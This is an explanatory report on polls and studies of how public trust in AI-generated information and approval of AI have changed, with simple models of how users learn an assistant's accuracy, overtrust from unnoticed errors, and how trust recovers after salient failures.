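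Gallup and the nonprofit West Health asked people how much they trust or distrust the accuracy of AI health information. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports that only 4% of those who had used AI for health information strongly trusted it. The answer options included "neither trust nor distrust", which AP-NORC doesn't offer, so the two polls can't be combined. West Health-Gallup's page for this question, *Trust in accuracy of AI-generated health information*, also warns that anyone looking for a trend should account for differences in survey mode between fielding periods. Neither the West Health-Gallup nor the AP-NORC health figures yield a yearly rate of change.

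### Approval went the other way

While doubt about AI information eased, Americans came to expect more harm from AI itself. In Quinnipiac University's polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points. The share expecting more good fell only 4 points, from 38% to 34%, while the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Among people who had an opinion, the share expecting more harm rose by a slightly smaller 8 points, from 54% to 62%.

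AP-NORC's August 2026 poll shows the divergence most clearly. The same 1,036 people answered questions about AI information and about AI's effect on society, so differences between pollsters can't explain it. They were less doubtful about AI information than the 2024 sample. Yet 52% expected AI to hurt society over the next ten years, up from 44% in September 2025, and the share expecting it to help fell from 22% to 14%.

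This is probably because approval depends on things that have little to do with whether a chatbot's answers are right. In the year to March 2026, the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac University that AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%. In AP-NORC's polls, the share expecting AI to hurt the environment rose from 33% to 44% in under a year. Concern about how AI would affect the way people get information did not rise. The share who were more concerned than excited about it was 52% in 2024 and 47% in 2026, a difference within the margin of error.

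However, the share of people who told AP-NORC that they thought AI would hurt them personally was 26% in both September 2025 and August 2026. This conflicts with Quinnipiac University's result for daily life, and the answer options may again be the reason. AP-NORC let people say that AI would not make much difference or that they weren't sure, and in 2026 more than half did so.

People who trust AI information also tend to approve of AI. In NORC's November 2025 survey, most of those with at least some trust expected AI to make society better, compared with about a quarter of those with not much trust and 5% of those with none. Average trust and average approval can still diverge. If news about layoffs makes everyone a little gloomier about AI, whatever they think of its answers, approval falls across the board, but people who trust AI information still approve of AI more than others do.

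Approval has not fallen in every series. The University of South Carolina's *AI Public Opinion Tracker at USC* describes four waves of a national survey between mid-2024 and December 2025, in which positive views of AI's effect on society rose to a majority while a growing share of respondents thought that AI increases misinformation. The South Carolina survey asked about the effects of both AI and science on society, while Quinnipiac University asked people to predict whether AI would do harm or good in daily life, so respondents may have had quite different things in mind. The AP-NORC and Quinnipiac results deserve more weight because both organizations draw random samples and both found a large increase in expected harm, but the conflict is a reason to doubt any exact rate of change.

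### Who changed their mind

Polls that interview new people each time can measure the average but not individual changes. If the average stays at 40%, perhaps nobody has moved, or perhaps a fifth of the public has moved one way and a fifth the other. To find out, a pollster has to interview the same people again. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026, and interviewed 1,241 of them again in June and July.

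No question asked in both waves measured trust in AI's answers. The closest was asked only in the summer, when 51% expected AI to have a negative impact on the accuracy of online news and information over ten years and 12% expected a positive one. But both waves asked about AI's expected impact on the country and support for nearby data centers, and the responses show how much individuals' attitudes towards AI changed.

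The average expected impact hardly changed. The share who thought AI's impact on the United States would be negative went from 42% to 39%, with a 95% interval for the change from a 7-point fall to a 2-point rise. If that share had risen at the pace of Quinnipiac University's daily-life question, it would have gone up 4 points in those four months. As far as the two questions are comparable, the previous year's shift toward negative views had at least slowed. Meanwhile, opposition to new data centers in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%.

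The Annenberg Public Policy Center also published the correlation between each person's answers in the two waves, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their position relative to everyone else. The correlation was 0.64 for expected impact and 0.55 for data centers. For expected impact, the first answer therefore accounts for about 41% (0.64 squared) of the variation in the second. The rest is partly real change and partly noise, because a person with no settled view may say "somewhat negative" one day and "equal" the next. Two interviews can't separate real change from noise. A third would help, since noise lowers the correlation by a similar amount whether the interviews are four months apart or eight, while real changes accumulate.

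The width of the published intervals can be used to estimate roughly how many people switched. If each person scores +1 for joining the negative side, −1 for leaving it and 0 for staying put, the average score is the net change, and the spread of the scores depends on how many people switched. Assuming that weighting reduces precision as much in the panel as in the full sample, the interval widths imply that about 26% of people switched on each question. On expected impact, about 13% joined the negative side and 14% left it, so the changes nearly cancelled. On data centers, about 19% moved into opposition and only 7% moved out.

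So the same amount of individual movement produced no change in one average and a large change in the other. Even when a trust series is flat, as Quinnipiac University's is, a quarter of respondents may be changing their answers every few months. The average depends on whether something pushes most of those people in the same direction.

Interviewing the same people twice also estimates the average change more precisely, because each person serves as their own comparison. For data centers, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's margin of error was 3.6 points when it compared each person with themselves and 4.9 points when it compared the two full samples. A panel can therefore detect a slow change in trust sooner than separate samples of the same size.

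### Evidence from the United Kingdom

The most detailed recent survey outside the United States measured trust only once, so it doesn't show how fast trust is changing. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 about their trust in the accuracy of information from chatbots. The share who trusted it at least somewhat was 63% for elections, 67% for health, 69% for legal matters, and 70% or slightly more for climate change and public services, but only 38% for advice on personal relationships. Each person answered for two of the six topics, so each figure is based on roughly 670 people.

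These percentages cover everyone in the sample, but in effect they describe chatbot users, because 93% of respondents had used one, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC that Enock and Margetts cite. Enock and Margetts recruited people through Prolific, an online platform whose members volunteer for studies, and 59% of their sample had a degree.

About 68% of the sample used a chatbot at least weekly, compared with 35% in the Ipsos survey, and weekly users had 3 to 4.5 times the odds of trusting its information. A rough correction to 35% weekly users would lower trust in health information from 67% to about 57%. That is much closer to the 50% of Americans who told NORC a month earlier that they had at least some trust in AI information.

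Enock and Margetts present their results as a baseline for measuring later changes. A second round with the same platform and questions could show how fast trust changes in Britain, and the large share of users in the sample would matter less if it stayed about the same. Comparing their figures with an earlier British survey of the general public would show a large apparent rise in trust, caused mainly by the difference between the samples.

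### Changes per year

The table converts each change to a yearly rate. The 95% margins cover only sampling error. Where a pollster gave no margin for one of the rounds, the calculation assumes that round was as precise for its sample size as the later one. The margin for Conjointly comes from a straight line fitted to its waves since the end of 2023.

Changes measured over short intervals produce extreme yearly rates with wide margins of error. Opposition to data centers rose by 12 or 13 points in four months, depending on the method, or 38 points a year. At that pace, almost everyone in the country would be opposed by the summer of 2027. Yearly rates allow the series to be compared, but those in the two Annenberg rows are poor predictors of the change over a full year.

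| Series and answer | Period | Observed change | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust in AI information** | | | |
| AP-NORC: not confident that it is reliable | Aug 2024 – Aug 2026 | 64% to 49% | −7.5 ± 3 |
| AP-NORC: the same, from the first poll (wording differs) | Oct 2023 – Aug 2026 | 61% to 49% | −4 ± 2 |
| AP-NORC: extremely or very confident | Aug 2024 – Aug 2026 | 5% to 9% | +2 ± 1.5 |
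| AP-NORC: chat results rarely or never based on facts | Aug 2024 – Aug 2026 | 51% to 41% | −5 ± 3 |
| AP-NORC: little or no trust in chatbots on government | Aug 2024 – Aug 2026 | 81% to 71% | −5 ± 2.5 |
| Quinnipiac University: can trust it most or almost all of the time | Apr 2025 – Mar 2026 | 22% to 21% | −1 ± 4 |
| **Trust in AI software** | | | |
| Conjointly, in Lee: software that uses AI is trustworthy | Dec 2023 – Dec 2025 | No upward trend | About 0 ± 2 |
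| **Approval of AI** | | | |
| Quinnipiac University: more harm than good in daily life | Apr 2025 – Mar 2026 | 44% to 55% | +12 ± 5 |
| AP-NORC: will hurt society | Sept 2025 – Aug 2026 | 44% to 52% | +9 ± 5 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: negative impact on the US (same people) | Feb/Mar – June/July 2026 | −1.4 points | −4 ± 11 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: oppose local data centers (same people) | Feb/Mar – June/July 2026 | +12.5 points | +38 ± 11 |

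## How familiarity changes trust

Doubt about AI information was easing in AP-NORC's polls while millions of Americans were trying chatbots for the first time, but the timing alone doesn't show that one caused the other. Using an AI system can teach people how accurate it is, or it can leave them with a wrong estimate.

### Learning from one answer at a time

Bayesian updating is a rule from probability theory for revising a belief as evidence comes in. Suppose a new user starts with a belief worth ten remembered answers, 6 right and 4 wrong, and so expects 60% accuracy. Every further answer adds one to the count of right answers or the count of wrong ones, and the user's estimate is the share that were right:

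*p* = (6 + right answers seen) / (10 + all answers seen)

Suppose the assistant is right 90% of the time, and a user who catches every error starts with as much trust as if they had seen 6 right answers out of 10. After 50 more answers, 45 of them right, the user's count is 51 out of 60, so *p* is 85%. The calibration gap has shrunk from −30 points to −5, and it keeps shrinking with more use.

Trust changes fastest at the start. The first right answer raises *p* from 60% to about 64%, while one more right answer after the first 50 answers raises it by only a quarter of a percentage point. If the public learns like this, average trust should change fastest while many people are new to AI, and more slowly later. A firm opinion also slows learning. A user whose starting belief is equivalent to having seen 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones also starts at 60%, but reaches only 70% after the same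 50 answers.

Experience with an AI system can make people slower to recognize that it has improved. Suppose someone has seen 200 answers from an assistant that was right 80% of the time, and the developer then replaces it with one that is right 90% of the time. After 50 answers from the new version, this user estimates its accuracy at 81%. A newcomer who has seen only those 50 answers estimates 85%, which is closer to the truth despite having a fifth of the experience. The experienced user's estimate is lower because they treat answers from the old model as equally good evidence about the new one.

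### Errors that nobody notices

All of this assumes that users know which answers were wrong. Suppose a user notices only one error in five and counts the other four as right. After the same 50 answers, this user's tally is 55 right out of 60, or 92%, which is already above the true accuracy of 90%. With more use, the estimate drifts toward 98%, because only 2 answers in 100 look wrong to this user.

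If *d* is the share of errors that a user notices, the user ends up counting two things as right: the correct answers, *a*, and the unnoticed errors, (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*). The calibration gap after long use is therefore

*g* = (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*)

In the example, overtrust is 0.1 × 0.8, or 8 percentage points. It disappears only if the assistant makes no errors or the user notices all of them.

The inattentive user's trust passes the AI's accuracy of 90% after about 38 answers. Until then, use improves calibration. In the long run, this user's trust is 8 points too high, which is still a smaller error than at the start, when it was 30 points too low. But an equally inattentive user who starts at 90% is perfectly calibrated, and use makes their calibration worse. Familiarity reliably improves calibration only where people notice errors.

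Overtrust also depends on the subject people ask about. If the assistant is right 95% of the time and the user notices 80% of its errors, long use leads to overtrust of 1 percentage point. In a harder subject, where the assistant is right 60% of the time and the user notices 20% of its errors, it leads to overtrust of 32 points. Low accuracy and unnoticed errors tend to occur together, since a person who could not have answered a question usually can't recognise a wrong answer to it.

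A user can't catch every error but can avoid counting unchecked answers as correct. Suppose a user thoroughly checks a random fifth of the answers and ignores the rest when judging accuracy. After 50 answers, this user has checked 10 and found one error, as many as the inattentive user noticed. But the resulting estimate is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and it will approach 90% rather than the inattentive user's 98%.

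| Answers seen | Catches every error | Notices one error in five | Checks one answer in five and counts only those |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 75% | 79% | 65% |
| 50 | 85% | 92% | 75% |
| 200 | 89% | 96% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 98% | 89% |

Real users also reject some right answers. If the inattentive user also mistakes one right answer in ten for an error, trust settles at 89%, almost equal to the AI's actual accuracy, even though this person is bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. The rule also gives right and wrong answers equal weight, whereas people may well react more strongly to errors.

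### Studies that followed users

Few researchers have measured trust before and after people used an AI system. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) reports such measurements for 71 computer science students at the University of California, San Diego, who were learning to use GitHub Copilot, which writes and explains code. About half had never used it. The students answered the same questions before and after an 80-minute class, in which the instructor explained how Copilot works, showed it succeeding and failing, and set a short exercise. They answered them again after spending ten days using Copilot to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines.

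| Students' own account of their trust | After the class | After the ten-day project |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 49% | 39% |
| Stayed the same | 34% | 24% |
| Decreased | 17% | 37% |

The short exercise mostly raised trust, but the longer project had mixed effects. Of the students whose trust had risen after the class, 49% said it rose again during the project and 40% said it fell. Their reasons fit the idea that they learned from Copilot's answers. Among those whose trust rose during the project, 57% mentioned correct code, while 54% of those whose trust fell mentioned incorrect code. Of the 17 whose trust didn't change, 29% said that Copilot had performed as they expected.

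The students' trust ratings changed less than these self-reports suggest. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement with "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" rose from 2.96 to 3.08 after the class and 3.15 after the project, and neither increase was statistically significant. The biggest change was in students' sense that they knew what Copilot would do next, which rose from 2.59 to 3.58 during the class alone.

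The course required everyone to use Copilot, including students who didn't already trust it, which is an advantage over a survey. But there was no comparison group, the instructor's interest in Copilot may have worked as an endorsement, and ten days is short. Programmers can also run code to see whether it works, so they probably notice more errors than someone reading a chatbot's summary of a court case.

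In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German technical university three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Average perceived reliability of AI, on a scale from 1 to 8, went from 4.1 to 5.0 and then 4.9. Daily use rose from 52% to 64% and then 96%. Trust rose early and then stopped rising while use kept growing, as Bayesian updating predicts.

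The samples are too small to confirm that pattern. If the surveys are treated as separate samples, the rise from the first to the third is 0.8 points, with a margin of error of about 0.8. People also joined and left between rounds, and the share of students went from 43% to 61%, so some of the rise may be due to changes in who took part. Hümmer and colleagues had no comparison group, ran no significance tests, and describe their results as exploratory.

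Their study is more useful for understanding unnoticed errors. Participants solved four mathematical problems of increasing difficulty and could use ChatGPT if they wished. The share of correct answers fell from 95% on the easiest problem to 48% on the hardest. On the hardest problem, participants' belief that the solution was correct exceeded the success rate by about 35 points. Only people who had used ChatGPT rated their belief, while the success rate covered all submitted answers, so the two figures describe somewhat different groups. Even so, the gap appeared where people were least able to judge the answer for themselves.

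The largest study, *Exploring temporal and cross-national patterns* by Greussing, Guenther and colleagues, surveyed 4,320 people in Australia, Denmark, Germany, Israel, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States in the summer of 2023, and 4,449 a year later. The share who regularly used ChatGPT to look up scientific information rose from 9% to 19%, but average trust in generative AI was 3.4 out of 5 in both years. Because the study questioned different people each time, it is the least able to show individual learning.

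In 2024, people who used ChatGPT for science scored 0.5 points higher on trust than non-users and 0.3 higher than people who used it only for other things. Trust among the science users rose by 0.3 in Israel and fell by 0.2 in South Korea, with no common trend across countries. If another 10% of people had come to trust AI 0.5 points more, the overall average would have risen by only 0.05, which rounding could hide. The flat average therefore neither supports nor rules out learning from use. The average also leaves out the many people who answered "I don't know" to the trust questions. If non-users are more likely to have no opinion, the average will shift as they try ChatGPT and form one.

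### Programmers' trust over four years

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, has surveyed tens of thousands of them about AI every year since 2023. The results seem to show trust falling as use grows. According to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), the share of respondents using AI tools in their work rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025.

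In Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), 43% of respondents trusted the accuracy of AI output, 30% distrusted it and 27% did neither. IT Brief Australia reported that trust was up one point from 2023. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reported that by 2025, 33% trusted AI output and 46% distrusted it, and that the most common complaint was answers that were almost right. Other summaries of the 2025 survey put trust at 31% or 29%, perhaps because they count different groups of respondents.

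A ten-point fall in one year would be faster than almost any change in the national polls. Programmers are the users best placed to notice errors, so if they began with too much trust, more use should have lowered it. But part of the fall may come from a change in who answered. In 2024, 37,302 people answered the trust question, almost exactly the number who said they used AI. If the 2025 question also went to non-users, about a fifth of the respondents had no experience to report.

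If 21% of those who answered in 2025 were non-users who all distrusted AI output, trust among users would have been 42% and distrust 32%, nearly the same as in 2024. This is the extreme case. Some non-users surely had a better opinion, so trust among users probably did fall if non-users' views were anything like the public's. A similar change in who was asked may help explain why unfavourable views of AI tools rose from 6% to 20% in one year, since the 2024 survey put that question only to people who used AI or planned to.

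Trust in AI among people learning to code fell from 49% in Stack Overflow's 2024 survey to 37% in 2025. Stack Overflow suggests that a new neutral option in 2025 accounts for some of the drop, but the 2024 survey already offered "neither trust nor distrust", so that can't explain it.

The series breaks in 2026 because the answer options changed. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI output, up from 31%. But the new options included "I trust it when I can easily verify the output", which 48% chose. Someone who would have said "somewhat distrust" in 2025 could choose that answer, so the two percentages don't measure the same thing. The closest thing to a continuing series is the share with a favourable view of AI tools, which rose from 60% to 62%, but that measures approval rather than trust.

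Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out other limits of the survey. People choose to take part, mostly after seeing it on Stack Overflow's website or mailing list. The question about AI use and the method of identifying professional developers both changed in 2026. Programmers who now ask an AI instead of visiting Stack Overflow may also be less likely to see the survey, which would leave its respondents more sceptical of AI than programmers in general.

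### Learning, selection and who counts as a user

Lee reports that across the 14 waves of Conjointly's tracking survey, 44% of people who had used ChatGPT agreed that software using AI is trustworthy, compared with 20% of those who had not. This 24-point difference may arise because people trust AI more after trying it, because people who already trusted AI were more likely to try it, or both.

Selection plays some part. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked the half of American adults who don't use chatbots why they don't. Six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason, followed by concerns about privacy and accuracy. About seven in ten said they were unlikely to use one in the next 12 months. So the remaining non-users include many who have already decided that the answers aren't good enough.

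More people joining the users can change the national average even if no existing user changes their mind. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of Americans used chatbots in February 2026, compared with 33% in an earlier survey by the same organisation, the Pew Research Center, in the summer of 2024. If 44% of users and 20% of non-users trust AI, average trust is

0.33 × 44 + 0.67 × 20 = 28% in 2024

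0.49 × 44 + 0.51 × 20 = 32% in 2026

Average trust rises by about 4 points, even though neither existing users nor people who stayed non-users changed their minds. The calculation combines two surveys and is only illustrative. Conjointly asked about ChatGPT and about software, while Pew asked about chatbots in general and changed the wording of its question between the two dates.

The newcomers, however, must have changed their minds, because they came from a group in which 20% trusted AI, and the calculation assumes that 44% of them do now. If nobody changed their mind, people moving between groups would change the average within each group but not the national average, which would still be an average of the same opinions.

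| What happens to the 16% of people who start using AI | Trust among users | Trust among non-users | Trust overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before they start | 44% | 20% | 28% |
| They come to trust AI as much as existing users | 44% | 20% | 32% |
| They keep the average non-user's opinion | 36% | 20% | 28% |
| They already trusted AI as much as users did | 44% | 12% | 28% |

In the third row, trust among users appears to fall by 8 points even though nobody's opinion has changed, so a poll of users alone would be misleading. In the last row, non-users seem to turn against AI because the most trusting of them have left the group.

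Conjointly's recent results look most like the third row. In October and December 2025, the gap between users and non-users narrowed because trust fell among users and stayed about the same among non-users. The share of people who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 29% to 54% over the 30 months of the survey. If 44% of users and 20% of non-users had trusted AI throughout, this increase would have added 6 points to average trust, but the average has shown no upward trend since the end of 2023.

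One reason may be that people who started using AI later are more doubtful of it. In 2024, men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to use chatbots, but by 2026 Gottfried and colleagues found no gap. They also found that women were about twice as likely to expect AI to affect them badly as well, while men were evenly split. As women caught up, users probably became less enthusiastic about AI on average. But long-standing users may also have lost trust, and Conjointly's figures can't separate the two explanations because each wave surveyed new people.

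New AI users also can't account for most of the change in AP-NORC's polls, where doubt about AI information fell by 15 points in two years. Even if every new user had adopted the views of existing users, doubt would have fallen by only about 4 points, unless the gap between users and non-users is much wider on AP-NORC's question than on Conjointly's. Some of the rest of the drop may come from people who read the AI summaries in search results but don't think of themselves as AI users.

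A pollster needs a panel to tell learning from selection. Suppose that, among people who start using AI, 30% trust it beforehand and 40% trust it six months later, while trust among people who never start rises from 20% to 23% over the same period. Selection explains why the starters began 10 points higher. News and other influences common to both groups explain perhaps 3 points of the starters' rise, and the remaining 7 points are the best estimate of the effect of using AI. That estimate may be too high, because some people start using AI when their opinion of it is already improving.

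### How often people check

The share of errors that people notice, *d*, depends mostly on how often they check. Someone who checks a quarter of the answers and catches 80% of the errors in those notices 20% of all errors, as in the earlier example. Most of the people Kelley and colleagues asked said they check at least sometimes, but "sometimes" could mean one answer in three or one in fifty.

Many programmers say their trust in AI output depends on whether they can check it. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 48% trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, another 16% trusted it only for low-risk tasks, and 7% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions. 93% called it at least somewhat important that an AI answer cites its sources. These figures describe what programmers say they need in order to trust an answer, not how often they open the sources. Stack Overflow's *The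 results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 16% said they visited Stack Overflow more often to check where an AI answer came from, down from the year before, while 64% visited less for simple questions.

People who are willing to check AI output also need the skill to do it. After the ten-day project, 37% of the students in Shah and colleagues' study wrote that Copilot needs a competent programmer who can find and fix its mistakes. In Hümmer and colleagues' study, people turned to AI most for difficult problems, and they were more confident that an answer was correct than that they could prove it.

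Well-written answers may also discourage checking. People tend to treat ease of reading as a sign of quality, and a fluent answer gives them no obvious reason to look further. Hümmer and colleagues cite research in which fluent explanations raised users' confidence even when the output was wrong. Greussing and colleagues cite an experiment in which people found the same information more credible in a conversation than as static text. Shah and colleagues describe an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without, yet were more confident that their code was secure.

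All three findings are about confidence or credibility. It is plausible that people therefore check less, but the experiments don't establish this. That inference is strongest for answers that take a lot of work to verify, such as a summary of a long report. When code crashes, users can see that something is wrong, however fluent the explanation beside it. Conversation can also help, and Greussing and colleagues cite a study in which a chatbot's interactivity reduced false beliefs about health.

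If people check less as their trust grows, trust reinforces itself, because each error they miss leads them to check the next answer less closely. Suppose the share of errors a user notices is 100% minus their trust, so they notice 40% of errors at 60% trust and 10% at 90% trust. With an assistant that is right 90% of the time, this user's trust reaches about 92% after 50 answers and 99% after 500, and keeps rising toward 100%. A single error that the user can't miss, such as a wrong train time or a rejected court filing, could interrupt this cycle and make them check more again.

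## How salient failures lower trust and how long the effect lasts

People may give an obvious mistake more weight than a routine success. The earlier user who notices one error in five has a tally of 55 right out of 60, or 92%, after 50 answers, only one of which looked wrong. If that error counts as ten, the tally becomes 55 right out of 69, and trust falls to 80%. Getting back to 92% would then take 99 more answers in a row that look right.

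Giving errors extra weight can be sensible. Someone who notices one error in five has probably missed about four for each one they caught. Let *k* be the weight of a noticed error, *n* the share of answers in which the user notices an error, and *r* the share that look right. After long use, trust settles at

*p* = *r* / (*r* + *k* × *n*)

If an assistant is right 90% of the time, *r* is 0.98 and *n* is 0.02 for this user. With a weight of ten, trust settles at 83% instead of 98%. A weight of about 5.4 would make it match the assistant's 90% accuracy. For a user who catches every error, any extra weight pushes trust below the assistant's accuracy, and a weight of ten would lower it to 47%.

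The order of the answers doesn't affect the final tally, but it does affect trust along the way. An obvious error in the first answer lowers a newcomer's trust from 60% to 30%, while the same error in the fiftieth answer lowers trust from 93% to 80%. At 30%, many people would presumably stop using the assistant and never see the good answers that could change their minds.

### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

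The best-known evidence that people judge machines' errors harshly is *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of its five experiments, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how applicants would rank among their classmates. A statistical model also predicted the rankings. Some participants first saw the model's predictions and the true results for 15 applicants, some made their own predictions and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. All of them then chose whether their own predictions or the model's for ten more applicants would determine a bonus of up to $10.

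People who had seen the model's results were much less likely to bet on it. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their confidence in the model at 2.49, compared with 3.04 among people who had seen no results. Seeing their own results did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves, although their errors were larger than the model's. In a later experiment, 1,036 people predicted airline traffic with errors almost twice the model's, but confidence in the model still fell from 3.75 to 3.34. Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw results from both the model and a person saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it.

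Part of that loss of confidence may have been justified. The model's ten predictions in the first experiment would have earned $1.78 on average, at $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth, so only about 18% were that close. Anyone who expected more from a model described as sophisticated was right to revise their opinion. The mistake was to lower their confidence in the model but not in themselves, and most people who were equally confident in both bet on the human.

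Other experiments found no aversion. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) measured how far people move their own estimate towards a piece of advice. Someone who guesses 100, is advised 200 and settles on 130 has given the advice a weight of 0.3. In six experiments, people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. The two results are compatible if people start out with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see mistakes. In the first experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had seen no results did have more confidence in the model than in themselves. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) reports that letting people slightly adjust an imperfect algorithm's forecasts makes them more willing to use it.

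Participants in the 2015 experiments made their choices minutes after seeing the errors, so the experiments did not measure how long the aversion lasts. They also learned the true result after every prediction, whereas chatbot users rarely learn whether each answer was correct.

### Confident errors and recovery

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, tracked people's trust in a simulated AI after it made confident errors. Each participant judged 60 of the AI's answers to invented questions, which nobody could look up. The AI gave its confidence with each answer. Participants decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then learned whether it was. The AI was normally right 70% of the time, and more confident when it was right. Some participants saw only normal answers, while others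 saw ten normal answers, then a run of wrong ones given with 70% to 100% confidence, then normal answers again.

| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents |
| 1 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| 7 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 9 | 5.6 | 5.8 |

After five errors, people bet 1.2 cents less than the undisturbed group up to question 40 and 1.5 cents less after it, so the effect hadn't started to fade. A single error had a small effect that chance could explain. Errors beyond the fifth did not lower bets further.

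People's judgment recovered better than their bets, which stayed cautious. Those who saw nine confident errors judged the AI's answers correctly 72% of the time up to question 40 and 84% afterwards, and those who saw five went from 86% to 90%. Lost trust also lowered their earnings. After the disturbance, undisturbed participants earned 5.2 cents per question, while those who had seen five confident errors earned 4.0. A third group, which had seen five right answers given with low confidence, earned 4.2, so underconfidence also reduced earnings.

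A bet doesn't directly measure perceived accuracy, because a participant could confidently bet that an answer was wrong. Low bets mean that people doubted their reading of the AI's confidence scores. The average session lasted 6.7 minutes, so the 45 questions after the errors took about five minutes. It's unclear whether a loss of trust that lasts five minutes would last a week.

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) describes a quicker recovery. When people relied on an AI prediction that turned out worse than their own would have been, they trusted the AI less on the next task. But seeing outcomes generally raised their trust over time because the AI was usually right. These analyses were exploratory, and the tasks were again predictions with quick feedback.

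None of these experiments used a modern chatbot. The studies of actual users by Ryser and colleagues and by Shah and colleagues found that errors had mixed effects on trust.

*In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) sorted 230,576 Reddit posts about generative AI, written between November 2022 and June 2025, by whether they expressed trust or distrust. Trust modestly outweighed distrust throughout, and the balance shifted around major model releases. The most frequent reason for either attitude was the poster's own experience with AI, which suggests that getting a wrong answer oneself may affect trust more than reading about one in the news. But the posts came mostly from forums devoted to AI, whose members use it a lot, and many of the posts labelled as trust or distrust are more about usefulness or slow service than accuracy.

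### How a public shock fades

A failure that makes headlines reaches millions of people at once, so it could move the national average in a way that scattered private errors don't. A simple model of such a shock has two numbers, the initial drop in trust, *s*, and the half-life, *h*, the time in which half of the remaining effect fades. After time *t*, the drop still left is

*s* × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

An 8-point drop in trust with a four-month half-life shrinks to 4 points after four months, 2 after eight and 1 after a year. AP-NORC's polls have a margin of error of about 6 points for a change, so the drop stays larger than the margin for only about two months, and a poll taken a year after the event would almost certainly miss it.

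| Half-life of an 8-point drop | Left after 1 month | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 4 months | 6.7 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| 12 months | 7.6 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| 24 months | 7.8 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

A yearly poll can therefore record very different drops in trust from the same scandal, depending on when it happens. If the drop has a four-month half-life, a scandal one month before the interviews appears as a fall of nearly 7 points, while the same scandal just after the previous year's interviews leaves almost no trace.

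Frequent shocks look like a lower level of trust. If an 8-point shock with a four-month half-life happened once a year, trust would average about 4 points lower than without shocks. If one happened every four months, trust would eventually stay between 8 and 16 points lower. A pollster who started measuring then would find low trust with modest swings, and might conclude that failures hardly matter.

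The model also assumes that trust fully recovers. Some people may change their minds for good, in which case the drop shrinks but never disappears. Telling a permanent loss from a slow recovery takes several polls over a year or more.

### Testing for an effect

To find out whether an event changed trust, a pollster needs answers to the same question from shortly before and shortly after it. Two or more earlier polls are better than one because they show which way trust was already moving.

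The pollster also needs a comparison, since trust may have shifted for other reasons. The estimated effect is the change in trust in AI answers minus the change in the comparison. Suppose trust in AI answers falls from 50% to 42% after a scandal, while trust in ordinary search results falls from 50% to 47%. The estimated effect is a fall of 5 points, because the other 3 points reflect a general decline in trust in online information. The pollster could also compare with people in a country the story didn't reach. People at home who hadn't heard of it are a worse comparison, because they probably follow the news less and use AI less.

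Such comparisons need large samples. With four separate polls of about 1,000 people, each with a margin of error of 4 points, the margin for the estimated effect is

√(4² + 4² + 4² + 4²) = 8

An effect of 5 points would be too small to distinguish from sampling error. Samples of about 2,600 people would reduce the margin of error to 5 points, but the pollster would still miss a true 5-point effect about half the time. Interviewing the same people each time also reduces the margin, as it did in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's panel.

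Finally, no other big story on the subject should break between the polls. This may be the hardest condition to meet for AI, which is in the news every day.

### Fear of self-driving cars after the 2018 crashes

Self-driving cars are a rare case where a pollster asked the same question before and soon after a notorious failure. Since 2016, AAA, the American motorists' association, has polled the public on whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. In the first poll, 75% were afraid (Automotive Fleet, *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars*, 2016). The share was 78% in early 2017 and had fallen to 63% by the end of that year (Claims Journal, 2018).

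In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. That month, the driver of a Tesla Model X also died in a crash in California, according to Insurance Journal (2018). AAA polled again in April, about four months after its previous poll. AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018) reports that 73% were now afraid, up 10 points. Among Millennials, who had been the least afraid, the share rose from 49% to 64%.

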